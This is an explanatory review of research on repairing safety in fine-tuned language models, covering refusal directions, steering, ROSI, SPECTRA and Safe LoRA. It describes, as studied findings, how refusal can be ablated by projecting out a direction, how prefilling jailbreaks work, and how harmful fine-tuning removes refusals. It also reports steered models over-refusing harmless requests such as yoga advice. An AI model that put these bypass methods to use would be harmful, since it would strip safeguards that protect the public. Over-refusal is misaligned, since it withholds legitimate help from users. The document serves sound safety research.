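# After Safety Repair: Restored Refusal or Removed Harmful Capability?

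## Refusal, harm recognition and harmful capability

Developers train large language models to decline certain requests, such as requests for help building a weapon. When a hospital or bank fine-tunes a finished chat model, meaning it trains the model further on its own data, the model often answers harmful requests that it previously declined. This can happen even when the new data contain nothing harmful. Several research groups have developed repairs that restore refusals with little or no further training. It is much less clear whether a repaired model has lost the ability to give harmful help or has only stopped offering it.

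*Safety at One Shot* (2026) tracks one model's responses to the same request before harmful fine-tuning, after it, and after repair. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, at first refused to help with a violent crime. The researchers then fine-tuned it on school mathematics problems mixed with 100 harmful examples, and it complied. A further round of fine-tuning on a single example made it refuse again. That example is very unlikely to have erased everything the model had drawn on to comply, but the transcript does not prove this, because the model could produce the same refusal whether or not it was still capable of helping.

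Other repairs involve no training. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, started from a publicly available finance version of Google's Gemma-2-9B. By their count, it answered 21% of a set of plain harmful requests and 71.83% of a set about finance. After they added a small correction to some of its weights, along a direction computed from the original Gemma model, those figures fell to 0% and 7.04%.

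This representation-level repair restores refusal by changing the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing a text), or the weights that produce them, along chosen directions. Its designers want it to change as little else as possible, and the repaired finance model scored within 1.3 points of the unrepaired one on FinanceBench, a test of financial knowledge. Keeping that knowledge is good for the bank, and it is also a reason to suspect that harmful knowledge survived the repair just as well, although FinanceBench does not test for that.

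### Three properties that can come apart

People who call a model "safe" may mean any of three things. Refusal is the behaviour of declining a harmful request. Harm recognition is an internal representation that marks a request as harmful, whether or not the model then refuses. Harmful capability is the knowledge and skill needed to give accurate harmful help, whether or not the model offers it. (A pharmacist can know which medicines are lethal together, can notice that a customer's question is suspicious, and can decline to answer it. Nobody would infer from the silence that the pharmacist had forgotten the chemistry.)

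The distinction has experimental support in language models. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) identified weights that contribute strongly to harmful answers and little to ordinary ones, in models of 8 to 32 billion parameters. They set these weights, only about 0.0005% to 0.001% of all parameters, to zero. The models then gave far less help with harmful requests, even when the researchers had disabled refusal, but could still detect such requests and explain what was wrong with them. Conversely, impairing refusal left the models' ability to produce harmful answers intact. Orgad and colleagues describe refusal as a gating mechanism. Such a gate controls whether the model answers without changing what it could answer.

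When the researchers fine-tuned the altered models on harmful examples, harmful answers largely came back, so much of the knowledge must have survived. The removed weights had been needed to turn that knowledge into written answers. Recovery was only partial, and some of the returned answers copied the form of harmful help without usable content. A model can therefore perform badly at harmful tasks while still holding most of what it would need to perform well. Unlearning aims for more than poor performance, since it means training or editing a model to make it lose particular knowledge.

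The table shows which properties a model has at each stage. The last column describes successful unlearning, whether or not any current method achieves it.

| | Original chat model | After harmful fine-tuning | After repair | After successful unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Present | Mostly lost | Present | Present or absent |
| Harm recognition | Present | Disputed | Disputed | Present or absent |
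| Harmful capability | Present | Present, perhaps enlarged | Disputed | Absent for the targeted knowledge |

Studies appear to disagree on whether harmful fine-tuning damages a model's ability to recognize harmful requests, even before any repair. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found the internal marking of harmful requests almost unchanged after fine-tuning on 50 to 400 adversarial examples. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), a study of models that write code, found that harmful fine-tuning turned the directions associated with harmfulness by 54.4° on average, while the probability that a response opened with a refusal fell to between 0.03 and 0.07. The two findings may be compatible, because a direction can turn that far and still separate harmful requests from harmless ones. If recognition did suffer, a repair that restores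 refusal might not restore recognition.

Whether harmful capability survives a safety repair probably depends on the repair. It almost certainly survives the one in *HyperSafe* (2026), which leaves the fine-tuned weights unchanged and adds a small safety network, with 3% to 4% as many parameters as the 7-to-8-billion-parameter model it protects. Fine-tuning had raised the average rate of harmful responses from 1–5% to 19–31%, and the added network brought it below 1%. A model can therefore have a harmful-response rate near zero while its weights retain the harmful capability.

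The repair in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues, 2025) changes the weights so that the model assigns lower probability to harmful text, while limiting how much its performance on benign text may suffer. Unlearning methods often pursue a similar objective, which could in principle weaken the harmful capability itself, not only restore refusal. Bach and colleagues nonetheless explain the repair's success by arguing that fine-tuning leaves safety behaviours "not erased but shifted" to less influential regions of the model, from which a repair can recover them. The low rate of harmful responses they report (3.0% for Llama-3.1-8B) is consistent with either restored refusal or removed capability.

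### The residual stream and the refusal direction

Repairs like the one applied to the finance model rest on a discovery about where refusal shows up inside a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers, a vector, for each token position. Every layer reads these vectors and adds its own contribution to them. The running total is the residual stream. If $x_i^{(l)}$ is the vector at position $i$ on entry to layer $l$, the layer updates it in two steps:

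$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big)$$

The attention step (Attn) brings in information from earlier positions, and the MLP, a smaller network within the layer, processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token. Because layers add to the stream instead of replacing it, a signal from one layer can influence all later computation.

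Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for such a signal by comparing averages. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the residual stream just after the instruction, where the model is about to begin its answer. For a given layer and position, let $\mu_i^{(l)}$ be the mean vector over the harmful instructions and $\nu_i^{(l)}$ the mean over the harmless ones. The difference in means is

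$$r_i^{(l)} = \mu_i^{(l)} - \nu_i^{(l)}$$

Averaging removes much of what is specific to one instruction, such as its topic or wording, and leaves what tends to distinguish the two groups. The calculation produces one candidate for every layer and position, and the researchers chose among them by testing how each affected the model's behaviour. The subtraction alone would not show that a candidate is related to refusal. A chat model usually refuses harmful instructions, so a difference between the groups could reflect the recognition of harm, the decision to refuse, or a mixture.

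The effect was strong in all 13 open chat models that Arditi and colleagues studied, which ranged from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. When the researchers removed the component along the chosen direction from the residual stream, the models refused far less often and gave unsafe answers. When the researchers added the direction while the models read harmless instructions, the models refused those. Gemma 7B, for instance, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying yoga might be dangerous.

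Gemma listed the benefits of yoga without difficulty before the intervention made it refuse, and there is no reason to think that adding one vector deleted that knowledge. The removal experiment supports the same conclusion. It supplied no harmful examples and taught the models nothing, so the unsafe answers must have drawn on knowledge the models already had while they were refusing. Scores on general tests of knowledge and reasoning also barely changed; Llama-3 70B went from 79.9 to 79.8 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The table therefore lists harmful capability as present in the original chat model. A repair that strengthens the refusal direction acts on the part of the model that these experiments could switch on and off while the knowledge remained.

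Later work has confirmed that the refusal direction strongly affects refusal, but it may not be the only thing that does. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) repeated the removal experiment and found that refusals of harmful requests fell from 68% to 20%, so some requests were still refused without the direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) worked with 11 refusal directions in Gemma-2-9B and found that steering could change the reason the model gave for refusing. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) studied reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, and found that refusal depends jointly on the residual stream and the written reasoning. Changing the activations had a weaker effect when the old reasoning text was kept.

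### How studies count a failure

A jailbreak is any technique that gets a safety-trained model to give harmful help it would otherwise refuse. It may work through the wording of the prompt or through access to the model's internals. In prefilling, a particularly simple jailbreak, the attacker writes the first tokens of the model's answer, usually the opening of a compliant reply, and the model continues from there.

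Researchers summarise the results as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests on which the model fails. Studies define failure differently. Chhabra and colleagues define ASR on plain requests as the share of responses that show no refusal pattern, and their finance model reached 0% by this measure. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counts only responses that a judging model labels unsafe. The definition matters for claims about capability, because a rambling, useless answer raises the ASR if all non-refusals count but may not if only harmful content counts. Both definitions count a polite refusal as safe, whether or not the model still has the harmful capability.

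Arditi and colleagues scored responses separately for the presence of stock refusal phrases and for the safety of their content. Orgad and colleagues came closer to measuring capability by using a grader that gives high scores only to specific, relevant help. But even that grader can't measure capability when the model refuses, so a test of capability must first get the model to answer.

### Knowledge from pretraining and knowledge from fine-tuning

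Harmful knowledge can enter a model at two points, and a repair may affect it differently depending on where it came from. Most of it comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text from an enormous collection. *Turning the Spell Around* (Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues, 2025), which presents a repair that writes a refusal direction into the weights, assumes that pretraining on such collections leaves models able to generate harmful content.

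Guo and colleagues fine-tuned models with an ASR close to 0% on 100 benign examples, and the ASR rose to as much as 85.7%. The examples contained no harmful content, so the models must already have had the knowledge behind the unsafe answers. The researchers' explanation is that safety training teaches a model to route its representations of harmful content towards refusal, and benign fine-tuning disrupts this routing near the output. A few safety examples restored it. Such a small correction is unlikely to have also removed what the models learned in pretraining.

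The 100 harmful examples in *Safety at One Shot* could have taught Llama some of the facts in the answers as well as a willingness to comply. Steering removes neither from the weights, because it only adds a multiple of a direction to the activations. A repair that projects the fine-tuning update onto a chosen subspace discards the rest of the update, which might include some of the new facts along with the new willingness. This repair would not change the pretrained weights, so it could remove capability that fine-tuning added while leaving the much larger amount from pretraining.

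*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) provides indirect evidence of how much a small harmful dataset could teach a model. The researchers pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on text filtered to remove biology material relevant to biological threats. These models substantially resisted later attempts to teach them the missing material, even after up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens. On that evidence, a hundred examples are unlikely to teach a whole technical field that pretraining left out, though they could well teach an isolated fact. The filtered models could still use the missing information when a prompt supplied it, so a model that lacks harmful knowledge may still give harmful help.

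### Three views of repair

Nearly all the direct evidence on repaired models comes from open models of about 7 to 9 billion parameters. The 2024 study removed and induced refusal in a 72-billion-parameter model, but it did not repair a fine-tuned model. The evidence is compatible with three views. The first is that repair restores only refusal, so anyone who gets past the refusal can still use the harmful capability. The second is that restoring refusal is the right goal, because refusal is what fine-tuning damaged and a model that understands harmful subjects has legitimate uses. The third and most demanding is that harmful knowledge itself must be removed, because someone will eventually find a way around any refusal.

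## How steering and projection repairs put refusal back

Some representation-level repairs add more of the refusal direction $r$ to the model's activations. Others keep only the part of the fine-tuning weight changes that lies in a chosen subspace.

The additive repairs are easiest to compare by following one vector. Take a weight matrix $W$ that writes to the residual stream and let $x$ be the vector that enters it, so that the output is $h = Wx$. Steering, ROSI and SPECTRA are three repairs that turn $h$ into

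$$h' = h + \beta r$$

for some number $\beta$. They differ in how they set $\beta$.

### Steering while the model runs

The simplest choice is a constant vector. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) studies the usual version of steering, which adds $\alpha s$ to the residual stream at one layer, where $s$ is a refusal direction and $\alpha$ sets the strength. (Here $h$ is the residual stream rather than the output of one matrix, but the arithmetic is the same.) Steering adds this vector at every token of the prompt and of the answer as the model writes it. A positive $\alpha$ pushes the model towards refusing and a negative one towards complying.

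Steering doesn't change the weights, so whoever runs the model can undo the repair by no longer adding the vector. It also removes nothing from the activations at the layer where it acts, since subtracting $\alpha s$ recovers the original activations exactly.

A constant push also applies equally to harmful and harmless requests. When Cheng and colleagues steered three models of 2 to 8 billion parameters towards refusal, the models answered at most 3% of 100 harmless requests. That was acceptable in an experiment on how steering works, but a bank could not use such a model. A usable repair has to push harder on harmful requests than on harmless ones.

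### ROSI writes the push into the weights

Rank-One Safety Injection (ROSI), which Abu Shairah and colleagues proposed in August 2025, makes the push permanent. It changes every matrix that writes to the residual stream by the rule

$$W' = W + \alpha\,\hat{s}\,\bar{w}^{\top}$$

where $\hat{s}$ is the refusal direction scaled to length one and $\bar{w}$ is the average of the rows of $W$. The added matrix has rank one, which means that whatever enters it, its output points along $\hat{s}$.

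Multiplying both sides by $x$ shows how large the push is:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,(\bar{w}^{\top}x)\,\hat{s}$$

Each row of $W$ produces one coordinate of $h$, so $\bar{w}^{\top}x$ is the average of the coordinates of $h$. The researchers reason that for an average input this gives a small, consistent push towards refusal. But the formula does not tie that average to harm, and when the average is negative, the push is away from refusal. This may partly explain why Chhabra and colleagues measured more new refusals of harmless requests after ROSI than after their own repair.

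Computing the direction takes very little data. Abu Shairah and colleagues normally used 50 harmful and 50 harmless instructions, but for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, a single pair raised the refusal rate on harmful requests from 89.8% to 99.1%. A direction computed from English prompts also raised the refusal rate of Yi-6B, another open chat model, from 34.6% to 77.8% in Arabic. A direction that can be computed from one pair of requests and that works across languages probably contains little information about any particular harmful subject.

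ROSI needs a refusal signal to copy. The researchers also tried it on the Dolphin models, whose developers had deliberately fine-tuned them to ignore safety. When the researchers computed the direction from the unmodified 3-billion-parameter Qwen version, ROSI lowered the share of safe responses from 50.0% to 33.6%. They then added a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) telling the model to refuse anything harmful. They computed the direction under that prompt, wrote it into the weights and removed the prompt. The share of safe responses rose to 86.0%. The model could therefore still represent refusal after the fine-tuning, and an instruction was enough to elicit it.

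ROSI restored little refusal when applied after ordinary fine-tuning. Llama-2-7B-Chat refused 99.8% of harmful requests before fine-tuning on a general set of instructions and 82.7% afterwards, and ROSI raised this only to 85.5%. When ROSI was applied before the same fine-tuning, the model still refused 98.6% afterwards. Abu Shairah and colleagues suggest that a rank-one update can't fully recover safety representations once fine-tuning has disrupted them. That can't be the whole explanation, because SPECTRA also makes a rank-one update, with much larger reported improvements on several fine-tuned models, though on different tests. SPECTRA takes its direction from a different model and sets $\beta$ differently, and either difference could explain the larger improvements.

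### SPECTRA makes the push depend on the output

SPECTRA (Spectral Refusal Alignment) is the repair that Chhabra and colleagues applied to the finance version of Gemma. They first run a set of harmful prompts through the fine-tuned model and record the vectors that enter $W$ at the tokens of the answer. With these vectors as the columns of a matrix $X$, the product $WX$ holds the outputs that $W$ produces on harmful prompts. A singular value decomposition, a standard way of finding the main directions in a matrix, then gives the $\rho$ directions that account for most of those outputs. If $U$ has these directions as its columns, then

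$$\Pi = UU^{\top}$$

is the projection onto the subspace they span. Applied to an output $h$, it keeps the part that lies in the subspace and drops the rest. The repair itself is

$$W' = W + \alpha\, r r^{\top}\, \Pi W$$

and multiplying by $x$ gives

$$h' = W'x = Wx + \alpha\, r r^{\top}\, \Pi W x = h + (\alpha\, r^{\top} \Pi h)\, r$$

So $\beta$ is now $\alpha\, r^{\top} \Pi h$. In effect, the repaired matrix projects its old output $h$ onto the subspace, takes the component of that projection along $r$, and adds $\alpha$ times that component to $h$. The component of $h$ orthogonal to $r$ does not change, because the rule adds only multiples of $r$.

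A two-dimensional example shows this. Let $r = (1, 0)$, let $\Pi$ project onto the line through the origin and $(0.8, 0.6)$, and let $\alpha = 0.5$. Suppose a harmful request produces the output $(4, 3)$. This lies on the line, so $\Pi$ leaves it unchanged. Its component along $r$ is 4, so the rule adds half of that along $r$, and the output becomes $(6, 3)$. If a benign request produces $(-3, 4)$, which is perpendicular to the line, $\Pi$ sends it to zero and the rule adds nothing.

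| Output $h$ | $\Pi h$ | $r^{\top}\Pi h$ | Repaired output $h'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) | (4, 3) | 4 | (6, 3) |
| (−3, 4) | (0, 0) | 0 | (−3, 4) |
| (1, 2) | (1.6, 1.2) | 1.6 | (1.8, 2) |
| (−4, −3) | (−4, −3) | −4 | (−6, −3) |

In the last two rows, the rule gives a partial push to an output that lies partly along the line, whether or not the request was harmful. It pushes an output that points the opposite way further from refusal. The rule only amplifies an existing signal, so it adds nothing when $r^{\top}\Pi h$ is zero. If a harmful request produced the output $(-3, 4)$, the repair would not push that output toward refusal.

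Chhabra and colleagues expect $\beta$ to be close to zero on benign requests because benign outputs should lie mostly outside the subspace. Their settings make this less obvious, because the subspaces they used have between half and three quarters of the full number of dimensions. A vector pointing in a random direction would keep, on average, the same fraction of its squared length after such a projection. The push depends on one direction, since $r^{\top}\Pi h$ equals the dot product of $h$ with the single vector $\Pi r$. The repair spares benign requests if their outputs are small along $\Pi r$, which has to be measured. They measured the push on one model, a medical version of Llama-2-7B-Chat. At the last token of the prompt, just before the answer begins, it was much larger on harmful than on harmless prompts.

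It is also hard to tell from the paper how strong the repair is. The reported values of $\alpha$ range from 0.01 to 0.1. If $r$ has length one, $\alpha = 0.01$ increases the refusal component of an output inside the subspace by only 1%, which seems too small to explain the repair's large effect on the finance model. But the researchers use a separate symbol for the length-one direction and write the update with the symbol for the raw difference in means. The effect grows with the square of that vector's length, so if the raw vector had length 10, the increase would be 100% instead of 1%.

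### Why the original model's direction works better

Fine-tuning can move the refusal direction, so anyone repairing a model must choose between the direction measured in the fine-tuned model and the one from the original. They must also choose a layer, because the layer with the most effective direction can change too. That layer moved from 14 to 13 in the medical version of Llama-2, and from 31 to 21 in a medical version of Gemma-2-9B.

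Chhabra and colleagues tried the combinations on the medical Llama, using a simplified update without $\Pi$. The original model's direction at the fine-tuned model's layer worked best, cutting the success rate of one automated jailbreak from 31% to 4%. The fine-tuned model's own direction at the same layer cut it to 25%.

The difference came from $\beta$. With the original direction, $\beta$ was strongly selective for harmful prompts at the last prompt token, but with the fine-tuned model's direction it was only weakly selective, so the update pushed on harmless prompts nearly as much as on harmful ones. Greater damage to the fine-tuned model's direction does not explain the difference, because the signal along both directions had weakened to a similar degree, each losing roughly a quarter of what the layer used to write along it.

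The same measurements show that the missing quarter of the signal was lost in earlier layers. When the layer's weights from before and after fine-tuning were given the same inputs, the change in weights explained almost none of the loss. The layer was receiving a weaker signal from the layers before it. SPECTRA therefore amplifies the signal further along, where about three quarters of it still arrives, rather than undoing the damage where it occurred. This result comes from one layer of one 7-billion-parameter model, and fine-tuning on other data might do its damage elsewhere.

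The repair leaves the earlier layers unchanged. They keep the changes fine-tuning made, including any facts the model learned, along with everything they held before fine-tuning.

### The additive updates erase nothing

Chhabra and colleagues stop at the formula for $h'$, but a little more algebra shows whether the repair could have removed information from the module's output. Write the repaired output as $h' = Mh$, with

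$$M = I + \alpha\, r r^{\top}\Pi$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. A square matrix destroys information only if its determinant is zero, because only then can it send two different inputs to the same output. For any two vectors $a$ and $b$, the determinant of $I + ab^{\top}$ is $1 + b^{\top}a$. Setting $a = \alpha r$ and $b = \Pi r$ gives

$$\det M = 1 + \alpha\, r^{\top}\Pi r = 1 + \alpha \lVert \Pi r \rVert^2$$

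The last step holds because projecting twice has the same effect as projecting once. With a positive $\alpha$ the determinant is at least 1, whatever the length of $r$, so $M$ always has an inverse:

$$M^{-1} = I - \frac{\alpha}{1 + \alpha \lVert \Pi r \rVert^2}\; r r^{\top}\Pi$$

In the two-dimensional example, $\Pi r$ is $(0.64, 0.48)$, its squared length is 0.64, and the determinant is 1.32. Applying the inverse to the repaired output $(6, 3)$ gives back $(4, 3)$. Likewise, anyone who knows $\alpha$, $r$ and $\Pi$ can multiply $W'$ by $M^{-1}$ to recover the fine-tuned model's $W$, up to rounding. The update erases nothing from this module's output, and SPECTRA changes at most one other weight matrix, in the same layer.

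ROSI passes the same test in practice. Its multiplier has determinant $1 + \alpha m$, where $m$ is the average coordinate of $\hat{s}$. In Llama-2-7B, $\hat{s}$ is a unit vector with 4,096 coordinates, so $m$ can't exceed 1/64 in absolute value. The determinant could therefore reach zero only if $\alpha$ were at least 64 in absolute value, far larger than the small push ROSI's designers intend.

The corresponding attack fails the test. To stop a model refusing, an attacker can replace $W$ with $(I - \hat{s}\hat{s}^{\top})W$, which deletes the component along $\hat{s}$ from the matrix's output. The determinant of $I - \hat{s}\hat{s}^{\top}$ is zero, and two outputs that differed only along $\hat{s}$ become identical. The attack on refusal therefore erases one direction out of thousands, whereas the repair erases nothing.

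The argument shows that information remains available to later layers, but not that they use it as before, which is an important limit. Later layers are nonlinear, so a change along one direction can alter how they process all the others. For example, transformers rescale a vector before each module reads it. In the output $(4, 3)$, the second coordinate is 60% as long as the whole vector, while in $(6, 3)$ it is about 45%. The coordinate itself hasn't changed, but a module that reads the rescaled vector receives a weaker version of it, and a large enough push would shrink that version to almost nothing.

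Cheng and colleagues traced some of this later processing. Attention uses scores to determine how much to read from each earlier position, and values are the content it copies. When the team held the scores at their unsteered levels, the effect of steering dropped by only 8.83% on average. It dropped by 64% when they held the values fixed and by about 45% when they hid the steering vector from the MLPs. A push towards refusal thus works mainly by changing what later layers copy and compute. It relies on mechanisms the model already has, and about a tenth of the connections after the steering layer were enough to reproduce most of the effect.

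The algebra shows that the repair doesn't delete harmful content as that content passes through the edited matrix. A model could still, in principle, keep every fact but become unable to put the facts to harmful use after such a push, even when something stops it refusing.

### Projecting the fine-tuning update

An older kind of repair works on what fine-tuning added. *Safe LoRA* (2024) applies to models fine-tuned with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a cheap method that leaves the original weights fixed and learns a small addition $\Delta W = AB^{\top}$ from two thin matrices. The repair needs no data and no training. For each layer it takes the difference between the chat model and the base model from which the developer made it:

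$$V = W_{\text{aligned}} - W_{\text{unaligned}}$$

The idea is that $V$ records what safety training did to the layer, so that an update lying in the subspace spanned by $V$ should be compatible with safety. The projection onto that subspace is

$$\hat{C} = V(V^{\top}V)^{-1}V^{\top}$$

The repair replaces $\Delta W$ with its projected version only if their cosine similarity, a measure of how nearly they point the same way, falls below a threshold $\tau$. A good balance between safety and usefulness required projecting about 11% of the layers in Llama-2-7B-Chat and up to 35% in Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

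Unlike the additive repairs, a projection can permanently delete information. Suppose fine-tuning had added $(-3, 4)$ to some column of the weights. Projecting the update onto the earlier line through $(0.8, 0.6)$ deletes that vector, and nobody could tell from the repaired weights that it had been there. SPECTRA left the same vector untouched when it appeared as an output. If the vector encoded part of a recipe that the model learned during fine-tuning, the projection removes that part.

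But the repaired layer has weights $W_{\text{aligned}} + \hat{C}\,\Delta W$, and the projection acts only on the second term. Even if the projection deleted the whole update $\Delta W$ in every layer, the result would be the original chat model, with all its harmful capability.

How much of the update the repair removes is a little puzzling. If $V$ is a square matrix of full rank, as the difference between two large weight matrices usually would be, then its columns span the whole space, $\hat{C}$ is the identity, and the exact projection changes nothing. *Safe LoRA* mostly uses a faster approximation,

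$$C = \frac{VV^{\top}}{\lVert V \rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert V \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $V$. This isn't strictly a projection. It multiplies the update by a different factor along each main direction of $V$, and the factors add up to $\lVert V \rVert_F$. Spread over 4,096 directions, they would average 1 only if $\lVert V \rVert_F$ were 4,096, which is implausibly large for the difference between a base model and its chat version. In the layers it selects, the approximation therefore probably shrinks most of the update to very little and leaves something close to the original chat weights. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, the paper reports a harmfulness score of 1.055 with the approximation and 1.18 with the exact formula, on a scale where 1 is safest and 5 most harmful. Why the exact formula worked at all is unclear, unless $V$ was close to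 losing rank in practice.

Abu Shairah and colleagues compared the two kinds of repair on a single fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat. Safe LoRA, which removes part of what fine-tuning added, raised refusal from 82.7% to 95.5%, while ROSI, which pushes the model along the refusal direction, raised it to 85.5%.

*Anchoring Refusal Direction* (Du, Fan and colleagues, 2025) describes ProCon, a method meant to prevent the damage rather than repair it. ProCon adds a penalty to the fine-tuning loss whenever the projection of a training example's activations onto the refusal direction moves away from its starting value.

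### Do safety subspaces exist?

Safe LoRA assumes that the difference between a chat model and its base model defines a subspace specially connected to safety. This is a strong assumption, because chat training teaches a model much else, such as following instructions and holding a conversation. In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption on five Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 7 billion parameters and concluded that it is false.

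Ponkshe and colleagues took the directions along which chat training had changed the weights most. They then fine-tuned the chat models on either mathematics problems or harmful answers, and kept only the part of each update that lay along those directions. Both kinds of update had the same share of their size there, and that share was no larger than in a random subspace. If the subspace were specific to safety, the two should have behaved differently. For both updates, though, the part along the chosen directions had more effect than an equally large part along random ones. The mathematics update improved mathematics more, and the harmful update made the model more harmful. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that a model's behaviour is sensitive to training of any kind along these directions. Directions taken from training on safe answers alone gave the same result.

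In their next experiment, which was closer to the conditions of a real repair, they mixed harmful examples into the mathematics data and tried to filter the harm out of the combined update. The filter reduced both usefulness and harmfulness. For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the full update raised accuracy on a mathematics test from 61% to 73% and the harmfulness score from 1.47 to 1.99 out of 5. With half of the directions discarded, accuracy was 65% and harmfulness 1.69. The filter had removed two thirds of the gain in mathematics and a little under three fifths of the added harm, no better than one would expect from simply weakening the fine-tuning.

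Safe LoRA projects only the layers where the update departs most from $V$, so the other layers may keep what the model learned about its task. Ponkshe and colleagues repeated their weight experiments layer by layer and found no single layer where safety was separable from general learning. Undoing fine-tuning in a well-chosen minority of layers could still restore refusal with a modest loss in task performance, even if there is no safety subspace.

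Ponkshe and colleagues extend their conclusion to activations, where it is a less convincing objection to steering, ROSI and SPECTRA. They found that the subspaces harmful and useful prompts occupy overlap heavily, and that harmful prompts sometimes overlapped more with mathematics problems than with other harmful prompts. But two groups can occupy the same subspace and still be easy to tell apart. If every harmful prompt sat at +1 on a line and every harmless one at −1, both groups would span the same line, but the sign would separate them perfectly. The difference in means picks up this kind of separation, which a comparison of subspaces can miss.

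In the medical Llama, Chhabra and colleagues found that harmful and harmless prompts were less well separated along the refusal direction after fine-tuning, but the remaining separation was enough for SPECTRA to push mainly on the harmful ones. Ponkshe and colleagues allow that high-impact directions might still help control a model's activations if researchers can constrain them properly.

Their objection is stronger against the idea that a projection might remove harmful knowledge. The projection would need a subspace that holds what the model learned about causing harm and little else. In these experiments, the updates from harmful answers and from mathematics problems overlapped more with each other than either did with the reversal of chat training. A projection broad enough to discard the harmful facts would probably discard much of the useful learning too.

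## The view that repair restores refusal and leaves the capability in place

A fine-tuned model that answers harmful requests has at least some harmful capability. If the repaired model lacks it, the repair must have removed it, and most repairs make small changes meant to do something else. That is the core of the view that repair restores only refusal. Set out in full, the argument has four steps:

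1. A safety-trained chat model has harmful knowledge from pretraining, an internal representation that marks requests as harmful, and a learned link from that representation to refusal.
2. Fine-tuning weakens the link but leaves most of the knowledge and the harm recognition in place.
3. Repair restores the link, or pushes the model towards refusal by another route.
4. Neither fine-tuning nor repair targets the knowledge needed to answer, so the repaired model could still give harmful help if something stopped it refusing.

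The last step of the argument has some mathematical support for steering, ROSI and SPECTRA, because their updates are invertible. Repairs that train the model further have no such guarantee, so in their case the argument depends on experiments, nearly all of them on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

### Separating harm recognition from refusal

The argument depends on the assumption that a model represents the harmfulness of a request separately from its decision to refuse. The usual difference in means can't establish this, because it may mix the two. Chat software wraps each instruction in a fixed template, whose closing tokens mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the answer. To separate harmfulness from refusal, Zhao and colleagues compared the residual stream at the last token of the instruction with the residual stream at the last token of the template. Both positions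 can carry information about the whole instruction.

Refusal depends a good deal on the template tokens. Deleting them lowered the refusal rate on harmful instructions from 96.0% to 58.9% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 100% to 85.3% for Llama-2-7B-Chat. Perhaps the model detects harm by the end of the instruction but selects refusal only while it processes the template.

To test this, Zhao and colleagues used cases where harmfulness and refusal come apart. Models accept some harmful instructions, and they refuse some harmless ones. (Llama-3 refused to explain how to "strangle options", which is a trading strategy.) For each layer, the researchers computed the mean vector $\mu_{\text{harmful}}$ over harmful instructions that the model refused, and $\mu_{\text{harmless}}$ over harmless ones that it accepted. They then scored the vector $h$ of each awkward case by which mean it resembled more:

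$$s(h) = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{harmful}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{harmless}})$$

At the last token of the instruction, the average score was positive for harmful instructions that the model accepted and negative for harmless ones that it refused, so the activations there were grouped by harm. At the end of the template the signs were reversed, so the activations were grouped by refusal, though in Llama-2 this happened only in the later layers.

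Sorting shows only a correlation, so the researchers also intervened. They computed a harmfulness direction from the first position and a refusal direction from the second. The two directions were nearly unrelated, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1 in Llama-2. Yet adding the harmfulness direction made Llama-3 refuse up to 94% of harmless instructions, and adding the refusal direction made it refuse up to 100%, so counting refusals would not distinguish the two.

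They therefore designed a task in which recognising harm and refusing require opposite answers. After each instruction, they asked the model whether the instruction could cause harm, and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. The model normally answers "No" for a harmless instruction. In Qwen2-7B-Instruct, adding the harmfulness direction changed this answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction mostly left it at "No". For harmful instructions, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed "Certainly" to "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not. Llama-3 behaved similarly.

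The result for the harmfulness direction is more convincing, because a vector that merely encouraged refusing language would have made "Certainly" less likely. The result for the refusal direction is harder to interpret. "No" is a refusing word, so pushing the model towards such words could hide a change in its judgement. The methods also differed. The researchers added the harmfulness direction only to tokens before the question, but had to add the refusal direction to every token because it did almost nothing when added only to the instruction.

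Harm recognition also seems to depend more on the subject of the request than refusal does. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for requests about hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with the directions for other kinds of harm, compared with 0.89 for refusal directions. A repair that strengthens a refusal signal common to all subjects is unlikely to change what the model represents about any one of them.

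### What survives harmful fine-tuning

Zhao and colleagues next fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 harmful instructions with compliant answers. The models began to accept harmful instructions outside the training data, but the harm score at the end of the instruction hardly changed, however many examples the researchers used. The harmful instructions that the models now accepted also still differed from harmless ones along a refusal direction. Adding this direction to harmless instructions caused refusals, though the effect weakened slightly with more training. Both the harm score and the refusal direction therefore persisted, as the second step of the argument requires.

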